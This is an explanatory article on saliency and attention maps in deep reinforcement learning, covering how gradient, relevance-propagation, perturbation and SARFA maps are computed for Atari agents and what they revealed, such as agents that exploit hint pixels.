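# Saliency and attention maps in deep reinforcement learning: explaining agents and training them

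## What are saliency and attention in an agent that acts from images?

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. When the network acts from images, such as the screen of a video game, it computes each decision from thousands of pixel values, and an observer can't tell from the decision alone which pixels mattered. A saliency map scores each region of an image by how much it affects a chosen output of the network. Attention is a mechanism built into the network that gives some regions more weight than others when computing a decision. Researchers use saliency maps mainly to study agents and attention mainly to build them, but the two share methods and, confusingly, vocabulary.

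### From a game frame to an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and an environment responds to them. Much of the work on saliency uses games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to play seven of these games from the screen alone. At each time step, the agent receives an image, picks one of the legal joystick actions, and receives a reward equal to the change in the game score. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the reward is +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one.

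The state is the full situation the agent has to deal with. A single Pong frame does not capture it, because a still image shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The usual solution is to stack the last four frames into one input, which gives the network information about movement (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, maps what the agent observes to probabilities of actions. Training aims at a policy with a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

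$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. A value function estimates the expected return. $V(s)$ is the estimate for a state, and $Q(s,a)$ is the estimate for taking action $a$ in that state and following the policy from then on. The difference, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is the advantage of the action.

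*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) shows the Q-values of a trained Pong agent at several moments of one rally. While the ball was still travelling towards the agent's paddle, every action had a value of about 0.7. A moment later, the value of "up" was still high, but the value of "down" had dropped to −0.9 because moving down would now miss the ball and lose the point. Once the ball had passed the opponent and reached the left edge, all the actions had high values again because the agent was about to win the point.

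The network behind these numbers takes in a stack of four 84 × 84 images of brightness values, each made from a 210 × 160 colour frame. The first convolutional layer slides 32 filters, each 8 × 8 pixels, across the stack in steps of four pixels. Each filter responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs, and the result is a 20 × 20 grid with 32 numbers at every position. Two more convolutional layers shrink this to a 7 × 7 grid with 64 numbers at every position. Each of these 49 lists of numbers is a feature vector that summarises a patch of the screen. Up to this point, the network keeps a rough record of where things are. It then flattens the grid into a single list of 3,136 numbers, which passes through a layer of 512 units to an output layer that gives one Q-value for each action. The code for an Atari agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still has this structure.

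Other agents output a policy directly. Their last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each action, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

The grid of feature vectors matters for attention because it is the last point in the network where values still correspond to locations on the screen. The correspondence is loose because each of the 49 vectors depends on a patch of 36 × 36 pixels, a size that follows from the filter sizes, and neighbouring patches start only eight pixels apart. A pixel near the middle of the frame therefore feeds into at least sixteen of the vectors.

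### Algorithms and test environments

Four training algorithms recur in this field:

- DQN, the deep Q-network just described, normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. Training moves the Q-value of the action taken towards the reward received plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state. The 2015 version scored more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 Atari games.
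- A3C runs many copies of the agent in parallel. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave it one network with two outputs, a policy (the "actor") and an estimate of $V$ (the "critic"), and trained it to favour actions with a positive estimated advantage. A2C is the synchronous version, in which the copies update together.
- PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reuses each batch of experience for several updates. To keep the policy from lurching, it removes any gain from making an action much more or less likely than it was before the batch, with a typical limit of 20%.
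- SAC trains the actor to collect reward while acting as randomly as it can, and it can learn from old experience. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed it with continuous control in mind, where an action is a set of numbers and not a choice from a menu.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) made hundreds of Atari games available through one interface, and most saliency studies use it. It is a poor test of whether an agent has learned anything general. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) pointed out that Atari agents meet nearly identical states over and over, so a high score may reflect something close to memorised trajectories. They introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with levels generated by a program. In the standard test, the agent trains on 500 levels (200 in the easy setting)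 and then plays levels drawn from the full range. This measures zero-shot generalisation, which is how well the agent performs, without further learning, in scenes it did not meet in training. Agents overfitted badly to small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in Atari, the agents became competent at the early levels but did very poorly when the order was random.

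The DMControl Generalization Benchmark isolates a narrower problem, in which the task stays the same and only its appearance changes. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, Hansen and Wang (2020) trained agents on simulated control tasks in one unchanging scene, then tested them with random colours or with natural video playing in the background. Such a video is a distractor, meaning visual content that varies but has no bearing on what the agent should do.

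### Four things called attention

Researchers compute a saliency map of a trained agent from outside its network. They pick one output, such as the Q-value of "up", and measure how strongly each part of the image affects it, using either the network's gradients or the change in the output when they alter parts of the image. The method is post-hoc, meaning that researchers apply it after training and it does not change the agent. Papers often still describe the result as the agent's attention. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), a study of agents with sharper input images, uses gradient maps to find where a network "directs its attention". It also calls a thresholded version of the map a mask, but this mask is an overlay for human readers that the agent never uses.

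Attention in the engineering sense is part of the network's calculation. The network computes a weight for each location and uses these weights, called an attention map, to scale or select its input or its features. In the common "soft" form, the weights make up a distribution over locations, so more weight in one place means less elsewhere. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes designs that apply attention to the feature grid and others that apply it to patches of the raw image, before any other layer. In both, changing the attention map can change the agent's action.

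A mask, in the sense that matters for training, is an attention map with values between 0 and 1 that multiplies pixels or features. Wu, Khetarpal and Precup (2021), in *Self-Supervised Attention-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, provide a clear example. If $f(x)$ is the grid of feature vectors for image $x$ and $\Psi(x)$ is the mask, with one number per grid position, the policy and the value function receive the product:

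$$\pi(a \mid \Psi(x)f(x)), \qquad V(\Psi(x)f(x))$$

Where the mask is 0.1, a feature vector (2, 0, 4) becomes (0.2, 0, 0.4), and where it is 1, the vector is unchanged. The mask values need not sum to a fixed total, so a mask can let through the whole screen or almost none of it. A low value at one position does not delete an object from the agent's input, because neighbouring vectors cover overlapping patches of the image and may still carry part of the object.

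Researchers use eye trackers to record where people look while playing, then compare this human gaze data with an agent's maps or use it in training. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites one comparison in which the saliency maps of PPO agents on Atari games became more like human gaze patterns over training. According to *What Can Computational Models Learn From Human Selective Attention?* (2020), the attention models of the 1980s to 2014 mostly used saliency algorithms and human data to imitate human attention rather than to explain a network. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, cautions that the relation between biological and artificial attention is not always clear.

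Surveys also mix these terms. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, notes that saliency maps are also called "attention maps" and "attention masks", and groups 32 works under one heading. Of these, 15 take their map from an attention mechanism inside the agent, 10 alter the image and 7 use gradients. A reader has to know how a heat map over a game screen was made, because a bright spot may mean that the output is sensitive to that region, that the network gave it a large weight, or that a person looked there.

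### From describing an agent to shaping one

Work on explanation usually separates post-hoc methods from intrinsic, or built-in, ones. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes an intrinsically explainable model as one whose structure a person can read directly, like a decision tree. Attention doesn't fit either category well. The map is built in, but the layers that turn the weighted features into an action are as opaque as they would be without attention, so the agent is still much harder to read than a decision tree.

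The better reason to build attention into an agent may be its effect on learning. An inductive bias is anything in a learner's design or training that makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) lists the architecture, the training algorithm and the data as sources of inductive bias. Convolution is an architectural bias. It applies the same filter across the whole image, so a network that has learned to detect the ball in one corner can detect it in another.

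Hansen and Wang's benchmark shows why an agent might need a further bias. The background never changes during training, so a policy that depends partly on the colour of the floor can collect exactly as much reward as one that ignores the floor. Training on reward alone then favours neither policy, and their rewards differ only when the floor changes colour. A mask that suppresses the background would bias training towards the policy that still works after the change.

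It could also lead to the wrong choice. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* points out that at least one of the generalisations consistent with the training data gets every new case wrong, so a biased learner can do worse than one that doesn't generalise at all. In Pong, the ball takes up a tiny part of the screen, and a mask that treated it as clutter would hide the object that decides every point.

Wu and colleagues observed that much of the earlier research used saliency for analysis rather than as an inductive bias. Even that analysis has been informal, and *Attention Trajectories* found only two studies that had moved towards systematic measurement. The same kind of saliency map can serve both purposes. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* takes the gradient of the value function with respect to the image, marks the pixels where it is large, and compares the marked areas across networks.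 *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes the gradient of a value function and keeps the top-ranked pixels, but uses the result to train the encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features.

Such a training signal can come from the agent's own saliency. An agent can also learn attention from the reward alone (which Wu and colleagues call top-down attention), from the structure of unlabelled frames (self-supervised attention), or from records of human gaze.

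### Why an agent is harder to explain than an image classifier

Most saliency methods were developed for image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. They are technically easy to apply to a policy network, which also takes in an image and outputs a few numbers. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the explanations transfer less well. A classifier handles each picture separately, whereas an agent's current state depends on its earlier actions, and it may be acting to bring about an outcome many steps ahead.

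Their example is an agent in a small grid that must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. An explanation of why the agent moved right might have to refer to the past (it had picked up the blue key), the future (the blue lock lies that way), or a preference between goals (it took a short cut over ice, at some risk of a penalty, because it gives speed more weight than safety). A saliency map covers only the current input. It might mark the blue lock, but it could not show that the agent is heading for the lock because it collected the blue key ten moves ago.

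Memory makes an agent's actions harder to explain with saliency maps. A DQN agent's input covers four frames, a fraction of a second of play, and a map can be drawn over each of them. Some A3C agents use recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, so the cause of an action may lie in a frame that is no longer part of the input. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus et al., 2017) concentrates on how the current state affects the current policy and offers only preliminary experiments on memory.

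Saliency maps are also harder to check for an agent than for an image classifier. When a classifier labels a photograph "dog", a person can check whether the map highlights the dog. A game frame has no correct label, and the reward for a good move may come thousands of steps later. The viewer has to assume what the agent should be using, and can easily read too much into a map that fits that assumption.

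An actor-critic network outputs both a policy and a value estimate, and each has its own saliency map. Greydanus and colleagues drew the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red. The Pong rally suggests how much the two can differ. When the ball is about to leave the screen on the opponent's side, its position strongly affects the expected return but hardly affects the choice of action, because the agent will win the point whatever it does. The value map should mark the ball, while the policy map for the same frame could reasonably be almost blank.

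## How is a saliency map computed for a trained agent?

Some saliency methods work backwards through the network from a chosen output, such as the value estimate or the logit for the action "up", to the pixels. Others alter the frame, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. A third approach trains a second network to find the parts of the frame the agent needs.

### Gradients

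The simplest method comes from work on image classifiers by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. A Q-value is a complicated function of the image, but very close to one particular frame $s_0$ it behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixel values:

$$Q(s,a) \approx w^\top s + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

The vector $w$ holds one derivative for every pixel. If the derivative for a pixel is 0.03, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the Q-value by about 0.0003. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives with respect to the network's weights during training, can also compute the derivatives for all the pixels in a single backward pass.

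Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to Atari agents. Their network splits after the convolutional layers into one stream that estimates the state value $V$ and another that estimates the advantage $A$ of each action, and it adds the two to get Q-values. The split allows separate maps for the two quantities:

$$\left|\nabla_s V(s)\right| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left|\nabla_s A(s, a^*)\right|, \quad a^* = \arg\max_{a} A(s,a)$$

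They put the grey game frame in the green and blue channels of a colour picture and the map in the red channel, so sensitive areas have a red tint. In the racing game Enduro, the value map covered the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage map was faint until a car was directly ahead. Papers often call such maps Jacobian maps, after the matrix of a function's derivatives.

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes to it. Suppose an output equals $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$, where pixel $x_1$ is black (0) and pixel $x_2$ is white (1). The gradient is 3 for the black pixel and 0.1 for the white one, although the white pixel supplies the whole output. An empty patch of screen can therefore be bright on a gradient map because something appearing there would change the output. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so the map can't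 show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output.

Gradient maps also tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the frame. *Attention Trajectories* used 20 copies, so each map takes about 20 times as much computation.

### Changing the backward pass

Another way to get a cleaner picture is to change what happens on the way back through the network. Most of these networks apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, after each layer. It passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Let $x$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and $g$ the gradient arriving from the layer above on the backward pass. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out three rules for what to hand down to the layer below:

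- The ordinary gradient hands down $g$ if $x > 0$, and otherwise 0.
- Deconvnet, an earlier visualisation method, hands down $g$ if $g > 0$, and otherwise 0.
- Guided backpropagation hands down $g$ only if both $x$ and $g$ are positive.

If three units have forward inputs (2, −1, 3) and receive gradients (−0.5, 0.8, 0.4) on the backward pass, ordinary backpropagation passes on (−0.5, 0, 0.4). Deconvnet passes on (0, 0.8, 0.4), and guided backpropagation passes on (0, 0, 0.4).

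In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed guided backpropagation, which blocks signals from units that lower the output under study. Their pictures of what drives an image classifier were much sharper than those from the ordinary gradient, but they note that the result is not a true gradient of anything the network computes. When applied to a game agent, the method can also miss danger, because danger often counts as evidence against an action and the method discards negative signals at every layer.

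Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the value of the output and not from its slope. It divides that value among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. If $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ and $q_{ij}$ measures the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, the relevance of unit $i$ is

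$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

The fractions for each $j$ add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The natural choice for $q_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times the weight that connects it to unit $j$, but positive and negative contributions then have to be handled separately. The $\alpha\beta$-rule multiplies the positive shares by $\alpha$ and subtracts the negative shares multiplied by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ to preserve the total. Suppose a unit has relevance 6 and receives contributions of 2, 2 and −1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the three lower units get 3, 3 and 0. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, they get 6, 6 and −6.

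*Attention Trajectories* uses $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ for its Atari agents, which again leaves out evidence against the output. For the layer next to the pixels, it sets $q_{ij}$ to the squared weight alone. This matters in games with black backgrounds, because a black pixel has value 0 and would otherwise receive no relevance. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) starts from the output for the preferred action and obtains 4 × 84 × 84 relevance values, one map for each of the four stacked frames.

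### Blurring part of the frame

Greydanus and colleagues found gradient maps of Atari agents hard to read. A gradient describes the change in the image that would raise the output fastest, and they argued that this change usually has no physical meaning because it produces a frame no game would show. They instead blurred a small region of the frame, a change a person can understand, and looked at how the output changed.

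Their method has four steps. First, blur the whole current frame $I$ with a Gaussian filter that has a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and call the result $A$. Next, choose a location $(i,j)$ and build a mask $M$ that is highest at that location and falls off around it as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Then blend the two images:

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. If the mask peaks at 1, the blended frame is fully blurred at the chosen location, about 60% blurred five pixels away and about 14% blurred ten pixels away. Finally, run the network on the blended frame and compare its logits with the original ones:

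$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \text{logits before} - \text{logits after} \big\rVert^2$$

For the critic's map, the score is half the squared change in the value estimate. Both maps use the same runs of the network. Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 frame (256 locations), then enlarged the result to full size.

The blur makes an object's position uncertain without adding a new object. The older choice, a grey square, adds edges and a colour that may affect the network's output. These agents had a recurrent memory, but the blur altered only the current frame, so the ball may get a low score only because the agent's memory still holds its earlier position.

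*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes three other ways to alter a frame, all from image classification. Occlusion sensitivity slides a plain patch, usually black, across the frame and records how much the chosen action's Q-value drops. RISE multiplies the frame by each of thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the average Q-value across the masked frames, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. LIME cuts the frame into irregular segments, blacks out different combinations of them and fits a simple model that predicts the agent's output from the segments left visible. RISE and LIME remove many regions at once, so they can detect a feature that matters only when another one is missing.

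### Removing whole objects

A map of pixels still leaves the viewer to decide which object a bright area belongs to. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, score objects directly. They find the objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and looks for places where the two agree. They then paint over one object in the background colour to make a new frame $s_o$, and compute

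$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

The score is positive if the object raises the Q-value and negative if it lowers it. If the Q-value of moving right in Ms. Pac-Man were 10 and painting over a ghost raised it to 12, the ghost would score −2 and count as a "bad" object. If painting over a cherry instead lowered the value from 10 to 9, the cherry would score +1 and count as "good".

This map takes little computation because a game screen holds few objects. Iyer and colleagues count two runs of the network per object, though the network needs to run only once on the original frame. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same score. But someone has to supply the templates, and the map can't show that an agent depends on something that has no template, such as the border of the screen.

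The sign of a score can also be misleading. The ghost's score of −2 means that the agent expects less reward with the ghost present. But if the ghost lowers the value of every direction by 2, it doesn't affect the choice to move right.

### Why a large change may not matter

The blur-based score has the same weakness, as a small example shows. An agent has two actions with logits (2.0, 0.5). Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18. Blurring the ball changes the logits to (1.2, 0.9), so the score is

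$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.8^2 + 0.4^2\right) = 0.40$$

and the probability of the first action falls to about 0.57. Blurring the score display instead gives logits of (3.0, 1.5). Both have risen by 1, so $S = \tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2) = 1.0$. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the difference is still 1.5. The probabilities have not moved at all. The map would show the score display as two and a half times as important as the ball, although only the ball affects what the agent does.

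In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) proposed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to deal with such cases. Their main example is a chess position in which White traps two black pieces by playing a bishop to b6. Removing the white queen changes the value of every move, so earlier methods mark the queen even though it has no part in the trap. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move more attractive, so some earlier methods also mark the pawn.

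SARFA computes two quantities for each altered frame $s'$. The first, specificity, is the fall in the softmax probability of the chosen action $\hat a$:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a), \qquad P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

A change that adds the same amount to every Q-value leaves $\Delta p$ at zero, which removes the white queen from the map. The other quantity, relevance, is meant for cases like the pawn. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, applies softmax to the remaining ones, and measures how far this distribution has moved using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they separate. It converts the divergence to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

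$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The harmonic mean is low whenever either quantity is low. In the two-action example, only one action is left after removing the chosen one, so $D_{KL} = 0$ and $K = 1$. Treating the logits as Q-values gives the following scores:

| Frame | Logits | Probability of first action | Blur-based score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
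| Original | (2.0, 0.5) | 0.82 | | |
| Ball blurred | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Score display blurred | (3.0, 1.5) | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0 |

A simpler fix, comparing probabilities instead of logits, would also make the score zero here. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because the maps came out sharper. A plausible reason is that probabilities barely change when an agent is nearly certain. If its logits go from (10, 0) to (6, 0), the blur-based score is 8, while the probability of the first action falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9975. The SARFA score for this change is about 0.005. SARFA maps are therefore likely to be faint where the agent is most certain, unless someone rescales them frame by frame.

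The relevance term can also correct the score less than intended. Suppose three actions have Q-values (2.0, 0.5, 0.5), and an alteration raises only the third to 2.0. As with the pawn, the value of the chosen action has not changed, but its probability falls from 0.69 to 0.45 because the third action now has the same value. $D_{KL}$ is about 0.22, $K$ is 0.82, and the SARFA score is 0.37, compared with 0.39 without the relevance term ($K = 1$). The correction becomes large only when the alternatives change far more than this. Still, on a set of 100 chess puzzles, Puri and colleagues found that combining $K$ with the change in probability matched the pieces marked by experts better than either quantity alone.

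SARFA scores changes to the input and works with any method of making them. Puri and colleagues removed pieces one at a time in chess and Go, and for Atari they used the blur from Greydanus and colleagues. They note that removing features can't show the importance of an absence, such as an open file in chess that makes a rook's move possible. They also note that scoring each feature alone ignores combinations. If either of two pieces is enough to guard a square, removing one may change nothing, so both will look unimportant.

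### Training a network to find the mask

In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) train a second network to select which pixels to hide. This self-supervised interpretable network (SSINet) takes in a frame $s$ and outputs a mask $m(s)$ for its pixels. The mask should hide as much as possible while the agent still acts as before.

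They first train the agent in the normal way, in their main experiments with PPO, and freeze it. The frozen agent then plays and records 50,000 pairs of frames and actions. SSINet reuses the agent's convolutional layers to read the frame and adds a decoder, which enlarges the small feature grid back into a full-size mask. Only the decoder learns. Its loss is

$$L = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \pi(m(s_i)\odot s_i) - \pi(s_i) \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert m(s_i)\rVert_1$$

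where the first part penalises any change in the policy's output and the second penalises the total brightness of the mask. No person labels anything, which is why the method counts as self-supervised. A larger $\lambda$ forces a smaller mask, and Shi and colleagues used this to rank features. In a driving simulator called Duckietown, the lane markings near the car stayed in the mask longer than the distant ones as $\lambda$ rose.

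The masks have sharper outlines than blur-based maps, but the method can't detect important features that are already black, because it masks pixels by turning them black. An important feature in Atari Tennis is black, so Shi and colleagues had to add a small value to every pixel before the method would work.

The masks may also not fully describe the original agent. When the agent drove with masked frames, its average return was higher than with full frames on nine of ten Duckietown maps. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the masks remove irrelevant information. But if masking had left the agent's actions unchanged, its returns should have been the same. At least some of its decisions must have depended on what the mask removed, so the mask doesn't fully explain those decisions.

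### Adding up saliency by object

*Attention Trajectories*, first posted in 2025, condenses many maps into a "hierarchical attention profile", which gives one total per object. Starting at the network's last hidden layer, the procedure uses relevance propagation to find the smallest set of units that accounts for 90% of the output's relevance. For each of these units, it makes a separate map of the input, adds up the relevance of the pixels that belong to each object, and weights the sum by the unit's own relevance. It then averages the totals over 50 fixed inputs.

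For moving objects in Atari games, the pixel labels come from coordinates in the console's memory, without template matching. An object's total depends on its size, since a wall of bricks has many more pixels to add up than a ball. Comparing the same object across agents or stages of training is therefore safer than comparing the bricks with the ball. The procedure also uses only frames in which every object is present and none overlap, which excludes moments such as the ball touching the paddle.

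### Cost and the choice of output

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need and in how much access to the agent they require.

| Method | What it scores | Access to the agent | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of tiny pixel changes | Inside the network | One forward and one backward pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive signals only | Inside the network | One forward and one backward pass |
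| Relevance propagation | Shares of the output value | Inside the network | One forward and one backward pass |
| Blur-based map | Change in all logits, or in $V$ | Inputs and outputs | 257 forward passes at the spacing described above |
| Object saliency | Change in one Q-value | Inputs and outputs, plus templates | About one forward pass per object |
| SARFA | Fall in the chosen action's probability | Inputs and outputs | Same as the alteration it uses |
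| SSINet | Pixels needed to keep the action | Inside the network | One forward pass, after training on 50,000 pairs |

Huber and colleagues timed several of the methods that alter the frame, using the same graphics card. Blurring around every pixel took about 23 seconds per map, around every second pixel 5.8 seconds, and around every tenth 0.3 seconds. At 5.8 seconds per map, a video of 2,000 frames would take more than three hours. The slowest version of LIME needed 34 seconds per map. Methods that alter the input are still the only option for some agents. The chess program Stockfish, which Puri and colleagues explained with SARFA, chooses moves by search, so there is no gradient to use.

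The choice of output can matter more than the choice of method. An actor-critic agent has separate policy and value outputs, so the researcher can choose which one the map describes. A Q-value combines the value of the state with the advantage of the action, and the state value is usually much larger. In a trained agent for the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average state value of about 15, while the best and second-best actions differed by only 0.04 on average. If one feature lowered every Q-value by 1.5 and another lowered only the best action's by 0.05, the first would dominate a map of the best action's Q-value, but only the second would change the decision. Relevance propagation from a Q-value has the same problem, since nearly all of the relevance it distributes comes from the state value.

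Huber and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate questions and use the advantage to study the choice of action. SARFA also separates them, but its scores are very small at this scale. With a gap of 0.04, softmax gives two actions probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the decisive drop of 0.05 gets a SARFA score of only about 0.02. The uniform drop of 1.5 gets a score of exactly zero, so SARFA ranks the two drops correctly, and its map is readable after rescaling.

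### Frames the agent has never met

Every method that alters the frame depends on how the network reacts to an image that the game might never produce. The blurred ball, the black patch and the ghost painted out of a maze are all outside the agent's training experience to some degree, and SSINet's almost entirely black frames are further outside it. A network's output can change because it has lost information it was using or because the altered image is strange, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes. Some alterations also break the game's rules. Puri and colleagues never remove a king in chess because the resulting position would be illegal, but their method does allow removing the paddle from Pong.

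Painting over an object often gives the most natural result, because the agent may well have seen a similar scene, such as a maze with one fewer ghost. But the change is realistic only if it covers the agent's whole input. If a DQN agent receives four stacked frames and the ball is removed only from the last, the input shows a ball that moves across the screen and then disappears.

Gradient maps partly avoid the problem, because they are calculated from the real frame alone. But they describe the effect of changes too small to see, and an agent may respond quite differently when the ball disappears. In tests by Huber and colleagues, maps made with blur did well when the test altered the frame with random noise and poorly when it used black, while maps made with black patches did the reverse. Blurring was therefore not the neutral compromise it was supposed to be. A map made by altering the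 frame shows how sensitive the agent is to that particular alteration, so a researcher has to choose one that makes sense for the game.

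## What have saliency maps shown about agents, and do they help people judge them?

Saliency maps have changed how researchers explain the way some trained agents play. They have also revealed agents that score well by relying on something irrelevant. The evidence for this second finding is stronger because researchers could check it.

### Strategies in Atari games

Greydanus and colleagues trained A3C agents for 40 million frames per game and studied the three that clearly beat human scores, in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The Pong agent defeated the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, and did not highlight the ball. After the winning shot, they highlighted only the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted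 to the opponent by learning a precise series of moves that works because the ball and this opponent behave predictably. From ordinary video alone, the agent had seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim at the top.

Another possible explanation is that the agent relied on its memory, which the blur left untouched. Greydanus and colleagues separately shrank the agent's memory vector by 1% and measured the effect on the policy. The effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, which fits this explanation, although they warned that the policy might be sensitive to any change at that moment. A match against an opponent that moves differently would have been a better test, because an agent that tracks the ball should cope and one that repeats a fixed series of moves should not.

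In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the brick wall so that the ball bounces around above it and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues found that the maps changed within a single frame, although they had expected possible tunnel sites to be marked from early in the game. In their example, the value map was fairly inactive at first, but 20 frames later it marked the far left of the wall and kept marking it for another 70 frames. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". But a bright area on a value map shows only that this part of the screen affects how much reward the agent expects, not that the agent is aiming there. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) later tested interpretations of this kind by changing the game itself.

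Saliency maps showed that the Space Invaders agent aimed at single aliens rather than spraying shots at dense groups, which video had not made clear. The policy map highlighted one alien before the agent fired at it, and the value map then highlighted the same alien as the reward approached. Half-trained agents showed no such pattern and seemed to fire upwards without aiming.

Greydanus and colleagues also looked at agents that had failed to reach human scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of several partly trained agents marked the corridors rather than the ghosts or Pac-Man. The corridors change appearance as Pac-Man eats the dots, so they reveal roughly where it is. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero, with no penalty, when a ghost caught it. They suspected that this was why the agent never learned to avoid ghosts. That is plausible,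 but an agent that is caught still loses all the points it could have earned later. They left the use of such insights in training to future work.

### The hint-pixel test

Nobody knew what information these agents were really using, so Greydanus and colleagues built agents whose source of information was known. They wrote a strong "expert" agent's most probable action into the top of each frame as a pattern of pixels, with one bright pixel for the chosen action, and then trained new agents to copy the expert. These agents could ignore the game and read the expert's action from the pixels. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels were random, so they had to use the game itself.

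After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games. This is good evidence that the maps can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in an agent's behaviour. But this was an easy case, because the hint contained the entire answer and was in a part of the screen where nothing else mattered. A shortcut that overlaps with a useful object, such as using the ball's colour instead of its position, would be much harder to see.

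They then showed 31 students videos of an overfitted agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and asked which had the more robust strategy. With the maps, the share choosing the control agent rose from 35.5% to 58.1%, and the share choosing the overfitted one fell from 48.4% to 25.8%. The share who couldn't tell stayed at 16.1%. When asked what the overfitted agent mainly used, 67.7% named the ball before seeing the maps, and the same share named the hint pixels afterwards.

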